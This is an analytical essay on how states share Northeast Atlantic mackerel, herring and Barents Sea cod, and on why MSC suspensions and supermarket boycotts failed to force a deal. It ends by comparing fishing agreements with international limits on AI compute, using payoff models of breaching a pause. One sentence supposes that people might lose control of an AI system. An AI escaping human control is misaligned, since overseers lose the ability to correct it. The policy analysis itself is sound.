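Assessors score each indicator on a scale up to 100. A fishery fails if it scores below 60 on any indicator, or if its average under any heading is below 80. A fishery that scores between 60 and 80 on an indicator can still be certified, but the assessors attach a condition, which is an improvement it must make by a deadline. For example, a fishery that scored 90, 90, 85 and 65 on four equally weighted indicators would average 82.5 and pass, with a condition on the last one.

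A fleet can hold the MSC label while its government has no sharing deal if assessors set a deadline for reaching one. The herring states have had no full agreement since 2012. *MSC To Suspend Certification Of Atlanto-Scandian Herring And Blue Whiting Fisheries* (Das, 2020) reports that in 2015 the assessors made a sharing agreement a condition of certification for both herring and blue whiting, with a deadline of 2020. The coastal states met in October 2020 and again failed to agree, so the assessors suspended eight certificates from 30 December. The affected herring fleets landed 600,000 to 700,000 tonnes a year, about half of all herring caught under MSC certificates.

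The mackerel fleets first lost the label in 2012, when assessors suspended their certificates, two years after the sharing agreement collapsed. They regained it in 2016, while the partial deal of 2014 was in force, and lost it again in March 2019. MSC's *Nations must act decisively at critical moment for North East Atlantic mackerel* (2023) blames the lack of an agreed framework, which left states free to set limits in their own interests.

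None of the suspended certificates appears to have been reinstated by autumn 2026. MSC's *North East Atlantic quota sharing agreement in urgent need* (2025) describes a sharing agreement in line with the science as a precondition for recertifying any of the three stocks. The four-party mackerel deal probably doesn't meet that condition, because it is incomplete and not in line with the scientific advice.

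### The buyers' campaign

Some buyers tried to secure an agreement before they stopped buying the fish. The Sustainable Fisheries Partnership (SFP) called on retailers to start a fishery improvement project for mackerel. In such a project, buyers usually keep buying from an uncertified fishery while they press for changes on a timetable. SFP argued that retailers had to step in because the negotiators had failed to agree even though they knew the fishery would probably lose its certificate and some customers.

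The North Atlantic Pelagic Advocacy Group (NAPA), a coalition of more than 50 retailers and seafood businesses, launched improvement projects for the three stocks in 2021. The projects were due to end in 2024, but NAPA's chair, Aoife Martin, had conceded by then that "the political deadlock has remained", and the group extended them to 2026, as ECO Magazine's *NAPA Continues Call for Responsible Management of Pelagic Fisheries* reported.

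NAPA also asked for smaller interim steps that would not have required the states to settle their shares. WeAreAquaculture's *North East Atlantic mackerel stock at lowest level in 20 years* lists a cap on high-seas catches at 10% of the total and limits on how much quota a state may carry over between years. NAPA also wanted whole mackerel to go only to human consumption.

Buyers began to leave when the projects were nearly over. In 2025, the British food company Princes switched its branded mackerel range to Chilean jack mackerel, a different species that is MSC-certified. The seafood company Thai Union and the Dutch supermarkets Albert Heijn, Jumbo and Lidl Netherlands also acted before any British supermarket did, according to FiskerForum's *‘The market is moving. The consequences are real,’ warns NAPA* (2026).

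On 26 February 2026, the British supermarket Waitrose announced that it would stop buying fresh, chilled and frozen mackerel by 29 April and sell off its remaining tins. Ocean and Coastal Futures' *Major UK supermarkets pull back from northeast Atlantic mackerel over overfishing fears* (2026) reports that Marks & Spencer also stopped buying, and that Morrisons said it would switch its tinned mackerel to Chilean fish. It also reports that Sainsbury's said it would buy no more after its October or November purchasing round without "clear and credible progress" towards an international agreement. By April, the Co-op and Tesco had taken similar measures, according to the French conservation group BLOOM, which then wrote with three other groups to 24 retailers in continental Europe.

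Losing the label did not by itself take mackerel off British shelves. Waitrose was the first British supermarket to act, seven years later. By 2026, ICES had also advised a 70% cut, and the improvement projects that had given buyers a reason to keep buying were about to end. The projects probably delayed the commercial penalty, though they also gave the states five years to avoid it.

Buyers kept pressing for change after ICES doubled its catch advice. Ian Gatt, speaking for Scottish mackerel catchers and processors, hoped that retailers would acknowledge the progress, Strong reported. On 6 October, Sturgeon (2026) reported in *Retailers Warn Europe’s Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing* that European supermarkets were calling for a lasting solution for mackerel and herring. Princes also kept using Chilean fish. In Retail Times' *Princes welcomes progress on mackerel stocks* (2026), its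 corporate relations director, David McDiarmid, said that sourcing decisions should rest on long-term evidence "rather than a single headline figure".

### How governments answered the supermarkets

Mairi Gougeon, the Scottish minister responsible for fisheries, told Waitrose in a letter the day after its announcement that she was "extremely disappointed". The letter, published as Gougeon (2026), in *Mackerel sustainabilty*, repeated her government's projection for the four-party deal, 107.5% of the total, and compared it with 127% before any arrangements. She also argued that the spawning stock would grow by around 8.5% under the four states' total, only slightly less than the 11.4% expected under the ICES advice.

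Gougeon's comparison makes the higher catch look nearly harmless, partly because a single year's fishing changes the size of a stock slowly. But it leaves out that, under the higher catch, the stock had a less than 50% chance of recovering above the danger line. Gougeon asked Waitrose to reconsider and offered to meet, but she did not offer a smaller quota.

The coastal states met on 5 and 6 March, about a week after Waitrose's announcement. In *Commission regrets lack of progress in coastal states consultations on mackerel* (2026), the European Commission complained that the talks had made no progress, despite earlier assurances of flexibility from several parties. The first official move after the British boycott came at the end of the month, when the EU switched to the four states' higher total. The boycott did not prevent this switch, though it probably did not cause it.

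### Did the fleets fish less without the label?

Mackerel is the best test because its fleets lost the label, regained it and lost it again. The averages below come from the ICES figures for each year.

| Years | Status of the label | Average catch (thousand tonnes) | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | Suspended from 2012 | 1,114 | 47% |
| 2016–2018 | Regained in 2016 | 1,095 | 54% |
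| 2019–2024 | Suspended from March 2019 | 993 | 23% |

The overshoot was worst while the fleets held the label and more than halved after they lost it for the second time, but this is weak evidence that the suspension worked. The average for 2016 to 2018 is high mainly because ICES cut its advice sharply for 2018, and without that year it would be about 39%. The low overshoot in 2019 came from higher advice and from quotas that the states had mostly set before the suspension took effect. The states then raised their combined quotas by 39%, from 864,000 tonnes in 2019 to 1,199,000 in 2021, while the advice rose by 11%. If losing the label had been a strong deterrent, quotas should have stayed low in those years.

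Even less changed for herring. The fleets caught 32% more than ICES advised in 2019, their last full year with the label, and 33% more in 2023.

The suspensions changed what shoppers could buy. MSC's *Governments urged to agree quota-sharing deal* reports that German shops no longer had any certified Northeast Atlantic mackerel in 2024. The share of herring products with the label fell from 83% in 2020 to 40% in 2024. These figures don't show whether the fleets sold less fish or earned less for it.

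There seems to be no published estimate of how much more these fleets earned because of the label. Mackerel prices reached a record in 2025, six years after the fish lost its certificate, according to Martin, who told World Fishing that the lack of agreement had contributed to price rises. Scarcity can raise prices enough to hide the loss of a premium, so the label may still have been worth something, but record prices mean that the fleets felt little pressure from falling prices.

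In 2023, the mackerel fleets caught 35% more than advised. Keeping to the advice would have meant landing about 26% less, so for a price premium alone to make up the lost income, each fish would have had to sell for roughly 35% more. The true figure would be lower, because boats would save fuel and a smaller supply would itself push up the price. But the label's share of any increase would still have to be large.

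MSC's financial model suggests that certified fisheries have twice the long-term economic value of others (Strong, 2026, *MSC model highlights value of certification*). MSC earns fees when companies use its label, so it has an interest in that result. Even if the model is right, the gain comes over many years, while a government that gives up quota has to answer to its fishing industry immediately.

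### Why fishers lose a label that governments control

Fishing groups held the certificates, but keeping them depended on an agreement between states. A crew could report every fish, stay within its quota, avoid every closed area and still lose the label. When the herring and blue whiting fisheries lost their certificates, Erin Priddle, MSC's director for Northern Europe, acknowledged that individual fisheries often make great efforts but "ultimately they cannot do it alone" (Crowley, *International action needed on herring and blue whiting stocks*).

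The assessors had this rule because a stock can shrink however carefully one fleet behaves, and a shopper who sees the label presumably expects the whole stock to be safe. But the rule gives each fleet a weak incentive to accept a lower quota. If one state lowers its quota, only its own crews lose catch, and the label stays suspended until the others agree as well. If the label returned, all the fleets would benefit, including those whose governments had conceded least. A state whose boats do not sell to shops that want the label has even less reason to concede. None of the eight certificates that MSC lists for the 2020 suspensions names a Russian fishery.

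The EU industry made this complaint in late 2025, arguing that the EU was the only party still keeping to the scientific limits. Baird Maritime's *Europeche highlights critical need for mackerel sharing arrangement* reports that the industry called the boycott "a slap in the face" for its crews. Europêche also warned in World Fishing's *EU fishers denounce advice to stop buying mackerel* that a boycott would hurt the EU fleet without improving the chances of a deal. The industry's fairness complaint was valid only until the EU raised its limit in March 2026. Its other argument, that the stock was still above the level at which managers should reduce fishing, failed once ICES put the stock below the danger level.

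Labeyrie Fine Foods, a French company, said it might take a more targeted approach if the states failed to agree, buying only from coastal states that were "championing sustainability" and supporting NAPA, according to Global Seafood Alliance's *Global Fisheries Innovation Award finalist*. This would reward a government for acting alone. But Labeyrie would have to decide which states were overfishing, and that depends on what share each state deserves, which the states themselves cannot agree on.

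The Rockall haddock fishery shows how the MSC label can work when fishers control the problem. The Scottish fishery, about 250 miles west of the Outer Hebrides, gained the label in 2018. It lost certification in 2022 because boats had entered protected areas with vulnerable seabed life, according to *Rockall haddock regains MSC label* (Strong, 2026). The industry joined MSC's improvement programme, got better access to vessel-tracking data so that crews could avoid the closed areas, and tightened its fleet management and self-reporting. Assessors recertified the fishery in September 2026, until 2031.

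The haddock fleet has around 30 boats, and the fishery's own organisation could fix the problem. The fleet got its label back after four years. The mackerel fleets have waited more than seven years for a decision their governments have to make together.

### Did the pressure still help?

The best case for certification is that it set deadlines in a dispute that had no natural end. Because of the 2015 condition, the herring and blue whiting states knew five years ahead what their fleets would lose, and when. The mackerel states later promised to reach a sharing agreement by 31 March 2023. Pickerell, Birch and Mynott (2023), who worked for NAPA, credited this promise to pressure from NAPA, the fishing industry and conservation organisations, and called it "highly significant". But the states missed that deadline too. The first new deal came more than fourteen months later and included only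 three of the six coastal states.

MSC and the buyers also kept the dispute in the news. MSC publishes the total excess catch of the three stocks, and in September 2026 its *Makrele, Altanto-Skandischer Hering und Blauer Wittling unter doppeltem Druck* put that total at 7.2 million tonnes over ten years. It also held a symposium on the deadlock in 2023. Ministers and industry leaders now defend their quotas to supermarkets as well as to each other. When Gatt appealed to retailers in October 2026, the industry also pointed to new rules that will require electronic monitoring on boats fishing for these species in UK waters from 2027.

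Buyers may also have hurried the four-party deal. When Iceland joined in December 2025, Princes had already switched to another fish and NAPA's deadline was four months away. But the fall in the stock also gave the states a strong reason to act, and the deal they signed was not the complete, science-based one that retailers wanted.

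## Where have rival states kept a sharing deal?

Norway and Russia have divided the Barents Sea's Northeast Arctic cod, the largest cod stock in the world, by the same formula since the 1970s. They agreed on the formula while on opposite sides of the Cold War, and Norway has cut its other cooperation with Russia to a minimum since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. *Det norsk-russiske fiskerisamarbeidet* (Jørgensen, 2026), a paper by a researcher at Norway's Fridtjof Nansen Institute, reports that the yearly cod talks have still ended in an agreement every time since 1976.

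### How Norway and Russia divide the cod

Norway and Russia's deal on Northeast Arctic cod rests on two treaties from 1975 and 1976. Each year, a joint commission sets the total catch, divides it and coordinates research (Brown 2026, *The Teetering State of Norwegian-Russian Management Cooperation of Northeast Arctic Cod Stocks*). It sets aside about 14% of the catch for others, including the EU and Iceland, and splits the rest equally between Norway and Russia.

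The Norwegian government's *Oversikt over fordeling av kvoter mellom Norge, Russland og tredjeland i 2026* shows how Norway and Russia split 250,000 tonnes of cod for 2026. They first set aside 38,346 tonnes for other countries, which leaves 105,827 tonnes each. Each then adds 21,000 tonnes of its own coastal cod, and Russia transfers 6,000 tonnes to Norway as part of a wider quota swap.

The two countries also split haddock equally, but Norway gets 60% of the capelin and 72% of the beaked redfish. The redfish share is close to the 74% zonal attachment that an independent study estimated. The equal split of cod is a political bargain that doesn't depend on where the fish are in a given year, so neither side can use a new survey to demand a larger share.

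Each country may also fish in the other's waters. For 2026, the Norwegian government's *Kvanta i 2026 for gjensidig fangst av torsk, hyse, blåkveite og uer* allows each side to take up to 200,000 tonnes of cod there, more than either country's whole quota. Russia uses this right far more than Norway does because the larger, more valuable cod are in Norwegian waters, where they move to spawn after growing up in Russian waters.

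Jørgensen describes the result as a "balance of terror". If the deal collapsed, Russian boats would probably lose access to the big fish in Norwegian waters, and Norway would have reason to fear that Russia would catch more young cod before they could grow and breed. Each country can therefore hurt the other badly without a trade ban or a tribunal. Because the deal has only two main parties, either would end it by leaving, and so could not keep benefiting from the other's restraint.

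Countries outside the deal have still caused trouble. In the 1990s, Icelandic boats fished without limits in the Loophole, a patch of international waters in the middle of the Barents Sea. Norway and Russia ended this in 1999 by giving Iceland a cod quota, and in return Norwegian boats were allowed to fish in Icelandic waters. The exchange stops whenever the total cod quota falls below 350,000 tonnes, as it has for 2026, according to the Norwegian government's report to parliament, *Noregs fiskeriavtalar for 2026 og fisket etter avtalane i 2024 og 2025*.

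After Brexit, Norway cut the EU's cod quota around the Svalbard islands by no longer counting British boats' past catches. The EU objected, and the two sides did not settle until November 2024, when they agreed on an EU share of 2.8274% of the total. Throughout the dispute, Norway and Russia kept splitting the rest equally.

### Overfishing and the controls on it

Boats still caught more than their quotas under a fixed formula. In 1992, officials discovered that Russian boats were overfishing on a large scale. The commission set up a working group, which became a permanent committee on management and control the following year. The two countries began to exchange catch and landing figures, and each lets the other's inspectors observe inspections of its boats. The committee also helped introduce sorting grids, which let small fish escape from trawl nets.

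The deal nearly failed in 1999, when the stock was shrinking and influential Russian shipowners wanted to keep quotas high. After 2000, Norwegian officials suspected that Russian boats were again catching far more than their quotas, while the Russians said Norway was exaggerating. Norway documented the excess, and ICES accepted its figures, but Russia did not. Even so, in 2002 the two governments adopted rules that tie the total yearly quota to the state of the stock.

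Illegal fishing remained a serious problem until 2007. From 2009 to 2024, the authorities found no illegal overfishing of cod or haddock. The Norwegian government credits stricter port checks under NEAFC, closer cooperation on control, and more attention from politicians and the industry. A joint analysis group also compared both countries' information on individual vessels. The control committee had existed since 1993 without preventing the overfishing, so the later measures probably account for much of the improvement. The stock was also growing, and larger quotas may have made cheating less tempting.

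The governments have sometimes set the total above the advice. The table uses figures from the Norwegian government and, for 2027, from the Institute of Marine Research's *Slight increase in advice for Northeast Arctic cod* (2026).

| Year | Advised catch (thousand tonnes) | Agreed total (thousand tonnes) | Total above advice | Catch (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 708 | 708 | 0% | 719 |
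| 2023 | 567 | 567 | 0% | 583 |
| 2024 | 453 | 453 | 0% | 453 |
| 2025 | 312 | 340 | 9% | – |
| 2026 | 269 | 285 | 6% | – |
| 2027 | 313 | 325 | 4% | – |

The largest excess under the deal between Norway and Russia is 9%, compared with an average overshoot of 39% for mackerel since 2010. Norway and Russia also cut their total by 60% between 2022 and 2026, while the mackerel states made no such cuts as their stock shrank. Norway and Russia's equal split probably made the cuts easier, because each country knew the other would lose the same amount.

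The cuts did not prevent a steep decline. From 2009 to 2019 the spawning stock was at its highest level since the Second World War, but by 2025 it had fallen below the level that scientists consider safe. The Norwegian government blames a shortage of young fish and catches that were too high for the size of the stock. Fishing pressure was above the level in the two countries' management plan even when they set the total catch at the advised level, which suggests that the advice was too optimistic in some years.

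### The agreement of October 2026

The sharing deal has recently had to survive sanctions. In autumn 2022, Norway closed all but three of its ports to Russian fishing boats. In July 2025, it followed the EU in sanctioning two Russian companies, Norebo and Murman Seafood, which the EU accused of involvement in Russian intelligence gathering. Both deny it. According to Russian sources that Jørgensen cites, the two companies catch 40% to 50% of Russia's Barents Sea cod. Their boats lost access to Norwegian ports and could not renew their licences to fish in Norway's economic zone.

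Ilya Shestakov, the head of Russia's fisheries agency, said in August 2025 that Russia would close its zone to Norwegian boats unless Norway reconsidered its sanctions within a month. Norway kept the sanctions, and the deadline passed without a closure. The threat was weaker than it sounded because Norwegian boats catch little of their quota in Russian waters. Russian fishing companies, which had much more to lose, urged diplomacy.

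Norway and Russia reached an agreement for 2026 in December 2025. Russian scientists had suggested an alternative estimate that would have meant a 7% cut in the total cod quota, while the official joint advice was to cut it by 21%. The governments settled on 16%. Jørgensen thinks Russia wanted to protect its access to Norwegian waters and its tax revenue from fishing, and to keep the EU out of the management of the Barents Sea.

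In October 2026, the commission met in person for the first time since 2019, in Istanbul. It raised the cod total for 2027 by 14%, to 325,000 tonnes (Bye, 2026, *Norway and Russia Have Reached a Fisheries Agreement for 2027*). Norway's fisheries minister, Marianne Sivertsen Næss, said that the sanctions on the two companies had again affected the talks. The commission followed the advice exactly for haddock and redfish but exceeded it by 7% for Greenland halibut. It also kept the capelin fishery closed, partly to leave food for the cod (Nilsen, 2026, *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas*).

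Norway and Russia kept cooperating on fisheries science even though ICES suspended Russian scientists in March 2022 and Russia later left the organisation. Their scientists set up their own group in the spring of 2022 and have advised the commission ever since, using the methods ICES had developed. In Istanbul, the commission approved a joint research programme for 2027 and extended the management rules for cod and haddock, according to Sedova (2026), in *Россия и Норвегия определились с общим объемом квот на 2027 год*.

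No outside body now reviews the advice, which is a weakness of this replacement. Also, since 2019 the Russian institute in Murmansk that had long worked with the Norwegians has answered to a Moscow institute, where Jørgensen reports widespread scepticism about ICES. The controls have weakened too. Russia responded to the company sanctions by suspending its part in the analysis group that looks for overfishing, so Norway would now find it harder to detect illegal fishing if it returned.

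### Herring and capelin

The coastal states that share the herring that spawns off Norway had a similar deal, but it did not last. They agreed on a long-term plan in 1996 and kept it when they renewed the deal in 2007 after a lapse. They also signed bilateral agreements on access to each other's waters, but the Faroe Islands still left the deal in 2013.

Norway and the Faroe Islands have since partly restored quota sharing. In 2024, Norway lowered its claim to 65.6% of the total, from a peak of 76%, to reduce overfishing, and Iceland and the Faroe Islands reduced their claims in proportion. That December, Norway and the Faroe Islands signed a deal giving Norway 64.18% and the Faroe Islands 10%. Faroese boats may now catch herring in Norwegian waters, and Norwegian boats may catch blue whiting in Faroese waters.

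The Faroese gave up more than half of the 22% they had been claiming. Their earlier concession, made under the EU's ban, did not last. The new deal gives them a benefit they would lose by leaving, but it is too recent to show whether that will keep them in it.

North Sea herring shows that countries can change a sharing formula without losing the agreement. Norway and the EU managed the stock together for decades, and Brexit then added the UK as a third party. The three have agreed on a total catch limit every year since. For 2026, they also agreed on a new formula that gave the EU 53.0%, Norway 27.7% and the UK 19.3%, even though the limit fell by 20%.

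Access to waters also helped here. The UK lets Norwegian boats catch up to 26,078 tonnes of North Sea herring in British waters. In return, British boats may catch up to 20,000 tonnes of the other herring stock, which spawns off Norway, in Norwegian waters.

The capelin stock around Iceland, Greenland and the Norwegian island of Jan Mayen is a less encouraging example. Norway, Iceland and Greenland first agreed to share the stock in 1989, and in 2018 they changed the shares to reflect where the fish had been migrating. Iceland gave notice to end the agreement in 2022. Iceland and Greenland then demanded that Norway's share fall to 1%. Norway accepted, having little choice because the fishing now takes place only in Icelandic waters.

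### What the comparison can separate

The table compares these four stocks with mackerel, whose sharing deals broke down after the fish moved into Icelandic waters and again after Brexit.

| Stock | Main parties | Have the fish moved? | Sharing formula | Access to each other's waters | Joint monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barents Sea cod | 2 | Yes, but mostly within the same two countries' waters | Unchanged since the 1970s | Yes, for the whole quota | Shared catch data and inspections, weaker since 2025 |
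| North Sea herring | 2, then 3 | No large shift reported | Revised by agreement for 2026 | Yes, for part of the quota | Shared catch and landing data |
| Capelin off Iceland | 3 | Yes | Revised in 2018, ended by Iceland | Norway still negotiating | Shared technical rules |
| Herring that spawns off Norway | 5 | Disputed | Lapsed in 2003 and 2013 | Between some pairs of states | Joint report on where the fish are |
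| Mackerel | 3, now 6 | Yes, into a new state's waters | Lapsed in 2010 and 2021 | Between some pairs of states | Joint report on where the fish are |

Political friendship does not seem to decide whether a deal lasts. Norway and Russia kept their sharing deal through the Cold War and the war in Ukraine, while Norway, Iceland, the EU and the UK failed to agree on mackerel despite much closer relations. Agreement on the science isn't enough either. The herring states have agreed on a total catch every year since 2017 and update a joint report on where the fish are, but still have no full deal on shares. For blue whiting, a similar report gave the EU grounds to demand a larger share, and other states followed.

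Joint monitoring seems to serve a different purpose from the sharing formula. Norway and Russia had used the equal split for well over a decade when they began to cooperate on fisheries control, and they kept using it while they argued about illegal catches. They have also reached two agreements since Russia left the analysis group. Monitoring probably helped keep boats within the total quota, but it cannot explain why the two governments kept the same shares.

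The other factors are much harder to separate. The cod deal has only two main parties, fish that stay mostly in their waters, a fixed formula and wide access. Of these, the mackerel states had only some access when their agreement collapsed in 2010. Any one of these differences, or all of them together, could explain the different outcomes. The capelin case suggests that moving fish can upset a deal even among three countries, and the 2007 herring deal suggests that access alone can't hold together a deal among five parties. The North Sea herring case shows that a third party can join without ending cooperation, but there the new party had just left the EU, and its boats were already fishing the stock.

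Cooperation may also have led to these arrangements, rather than the other way around. Norway and Russia may have kept their formula because it suited both of them, and countries that already cooperate well are more likely to open their waters to each other. All five cases come from one region, and Norway is a party to every one. Much of the evidence comes from the Norwegian government and Norwegian researchers, and Russia disputes part of their account of the illegal fishing.

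## Is limiting AI the same kind of problem as sharing a fish stock?

The cod deal between Norway and Russia is the fishing agreement that most resembles a possible agreement to limit AI, because two rival powers dominate it and each could badly hurt the other by leaving. The United States and China hold a similar position at the frontier of AI. But a data centre, unlike a fishing fleet, does not deplete a stock that its rivals also need.

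The table compares the two problems. Its last column gives the likely effect on a state's temptation to exceed a limit. No international cap on computing power exists yet, so these effects are inferred from the fishing record and the models below.

| Feature | Shared fish stock | Limit on AI | Effect on the temptation, compared with fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users deplete | Fish that others could have caught | No shared stock of computing power | Weaker: no rush to take it first |
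| Who bears the harm | All the fishing states, through smaller catches | Possibly everyone, including the builder | Weaker if the builder believes the risk is large |
| What a state gains | A bigger catch, perhaps a bigger future share | Possibly a lasting military or economic lead | Stronger |
| What officials measure | Tonnes caught | Chips or operations | Less need to exceed the limit, because developers can work around it |
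| Who gives scientific advice | ICES, with a yearly tonnage | Expert panels that recommend no limit | Stronger: each government relies on its own view of the risk |
| Main parties | Seven for mackerel, two for cod | Two at present | Weaker than for mackerel |
| Pace of change | Years | Months | Stronger: rivals have less time to respond |
| Correcting a mistake | Stocks can recover | Perhaps impossible | Could go either way |

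### What the two problems share

The ecologist Garrett Hardin described the basic problem in 1968, using a pasture open to all herders. Each herder gets the full benefit of adding an animal but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so together they add too many.

AI developers are in a similar position. A company or country that trains a stronger model gets the profit or the power, while people everywhere share the risk. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A country considering a cut to its mackerel quota faces the same pressure. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also holding back.

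No authority stands above the states in either case. Members of NEAFC can opt out of its rules by objecting to them, and AI has no international regulator. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Governments would also argue over shares if they capped each country's total computing power. A country with many chips could point to them as its track record, and a country with few could cite its population or economic needs. The country with few chips would resemble Iceland in 2006, which had the means to expand but no history to support its claim.

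### Is computing power a commons?

Economists call something a common-pool resource if it is hard to keep users out and each user's take leaves less for the rest. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies this idea to AI and argues that people can govern data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy as commons. His examples for computing power include publicly funded facilities in the United States and Europe, where many researchers share machines.

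Mackerel meet both parts of the definition, but a country's chips meet only one. A chip that is busy with one job can't do another, but its owner can easily keep others from using it. Rival countries may compete for chips from the same factories, but the factories can make more. In the fish war model, a fleet fishes hard partly because its rival will take some of whatever it leaves in the sea, whereas a rival can't take the chips a country leaves idle.

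Governments can also keep advanced chips from one another. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That month, the US also restricted Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres. By contrast, Norway can close its waters to foreign boats, but it could not stop the mackerel from swimming to Iceland. A state that can withhold chips can limit another state's AI without an agreement, though this also gives the other state a reason to make its own chips. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to make them.

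The rivals share the chance of avoiding a disaster. Each dangerous project may reduce that chance for everyone, much as each catch reduces the stock, but nobody can estimate it by sampling, as scientists do with fish.

Hardin's tragedy is not inevitable for any of these resources. Garrido-Merchán recounts that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed successfully for centuries. The lasting arrangements tended to define clearly who could use the resource and to monitor the users. The mackerel states no longer had a clearly defined group of users once the fish reached Iceland. For now, only a handful of companies and states have the chips to train the most advanced AI models.

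### What would a government gain or lose by exceeding a limit?

Suppose two countries agree to limit AI. If one exceeds the limit alone, it gains a lead worth 10 units and its rival loses 10. If both exceed it, neither gains a lead. Each country that exceeds the limit also raises the chance of a catastrophe in which each country would lose 100 units. If it raises that chance by 5 percentage points, each country's expected loss rises by 5 units. The table compares this case with one where the chance rises by 15 points. The numbers are invented to show how the incentives work.

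| Choice | Each breach adds 5 points of risk | Each breach adds 15 points of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the limit | 0 each | 0 each |
| One exceeds it | +5 for that country, −15 for the other | −5 for that country, −25 for the other |
| Both exceed it | −10 each | −30 each |

With the smaller risk, as in the fish war, each country does better by exceeding the limit whatever the other does, but both lose if they both exceed it. With the larger risk, exceeding the limit leaves a country worse off, so even two selfish governments would keep to it without enforcement. The incentive reverses at 10 points, where the expected damage to the builder equals the value of the lead.

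A government's beliefs about the risk matter more for AI than for fishing. The mackerel states could gain by overfishing even when they accepted the scientists' estimate of the damage. An AI power that believed the risk to itself was large enough would have no reason to exceed the limit. But a rival that thought the risk was small would still exceed it.

A more valuable lead raises the risk a government will accept. If the lead were worth 50 units, exceeding the limit would benefit a government until each breach added 50 points of risk. Governments may also think that a lead protects them. Bessent called the US lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using for cyberattacks. No state fishing for mackerel could claim that overfishing made it safer.

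The example also assumes that the catastrophe would hit both countries equally. If a model mainly helped criminals attack computer systems abroad, the country that built it would suffer little of the harm, and the temptation to exceed a limit would be at least as strong as in fishing.

### How much time would rivals have to respond?

Norway waited about four years before it responded to the Faroe Islands' larger herring quota by raising its own claim, and there were still plenty of herring to divide. If a country exceeded an agreed limit on AI, its rivals might have only months to respond.

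*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause the most advanced AI development. Both gain from the lower risk, but each is tempted to advance in secret. Each is deterred by the threat that the other will find out and restart its own work before the secret lead becomes decisive.

In Gan's main example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. But both countries' computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project started later in the pause would move faster. By month 24, catching up would take only 5.74 months. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries must spend more on monitoring each other, and after 18.9 months cooperation is no longer worth that cost.

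Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. The period is shorter when the rivals are more equal. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Gan says these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. His main example assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed. A lower chance would probably make cooperation less valuable and so shorten the pause the countries could sustain.

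Fishing limits may undermine themselves in a similar way if, as Bjørndal and colleagues suggested, states leave an agreement once the stock recovers. In Gan's model, the growing supply of chips makes breaking an AI agreement more tempting within two years.

Governments have also had chances to correct their fishing mistakes, and the herring that spawn off Norway recovered after collapsing in the late 1960s. Mistakes with AI may be harder to correct, because a country can't make its rival forget an algorithm, and people might be unable to regain control of an AI system once they had lost it. A cautious government would therefore have more reason to keep to a limit, but one that feared falling behind permanently would have more reason to break it.

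### A tonne of fish and an operation on a chip

Each tonne of mackerel caught reduces the stock by a tonne, so a quota limits the damage directly. Computing power is only a proxy for the harm an AI model could do, because the same number of operations could train a weather model or a model that finds weaknesses in software.

Safety researchers need computing power too. In Gan's model, a lab at full speed uses half of its computing power to make models more capable and 5% for safety research. A cap on the total could reduce both, whereas a catch limit doesn't stop scientists from surveying the fish.

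The argument for using computing power as a proxy for harm from AI is that officials can measure it. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph points out that cloud providers already track and bill for computing power by the hour. He proposes permits that companies could trade, but concedes that "Compute is not harm", so he would require fewer permits from developers with stronger safeguards. Someone would have to grade those safeguards, which would bring back some of the subjective judgment he hoped to avoid by regulating computing power.

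Computing power also becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, after two years, developers under a fixed cap could match what once took nine times as much computing power. Governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to hold capability steady. The same trend could bring in new entrants, because more countries could afford to build what only two can now.

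Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, also examined whether a cap would slow the development of better algorithms. In July 2025, he reported on 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how many operations the original researchers had used for each innovation and how powerful their hardware was, then counted how many of the 36 would have been possible under different caps.

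Even a very strict compute cap would have allowed about half of the algorithmic innovations Barnett studied. This was true whether the cap limited researchers to the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, or to the computing power of eight H100 chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, though some of those needed powerful hardware for testing. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

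Caps might do more than Barnett's figures suggest. He counted only the experiments in published papers, which leave out failed attempts and much of the later testing at large scale. The number of operations used to develop a typical innovation was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, so caps near those levels might slow progress. But researchers working under a cap would learn to use less computation. Barnett studied only pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, so his results may not hold for later stages. He recommended combining caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

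Compute is a proxy for the danger AI poses, so exceeding a compute cap means something different from catching more fish than scientists advise. When mackerel fleets stay within the scientific advice, they leave the advised amount of fish in the sea. But AI developers could all obey a compute cap while their models became more dangerous, and a country that exceeded the cap to forecast the weather might do no harm.

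### Who would advise on a limit?

The two closest counterparts to ICES are the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The report grew out of the UK's 2023 AI safety summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and a large group of experts reviews the evidence on AI's capabilities, its risks and ways to reduce them. The UN General Assembly created the 40-member panel in August 2025 and asked it for a yearly summary that informs policy without prescribing it.

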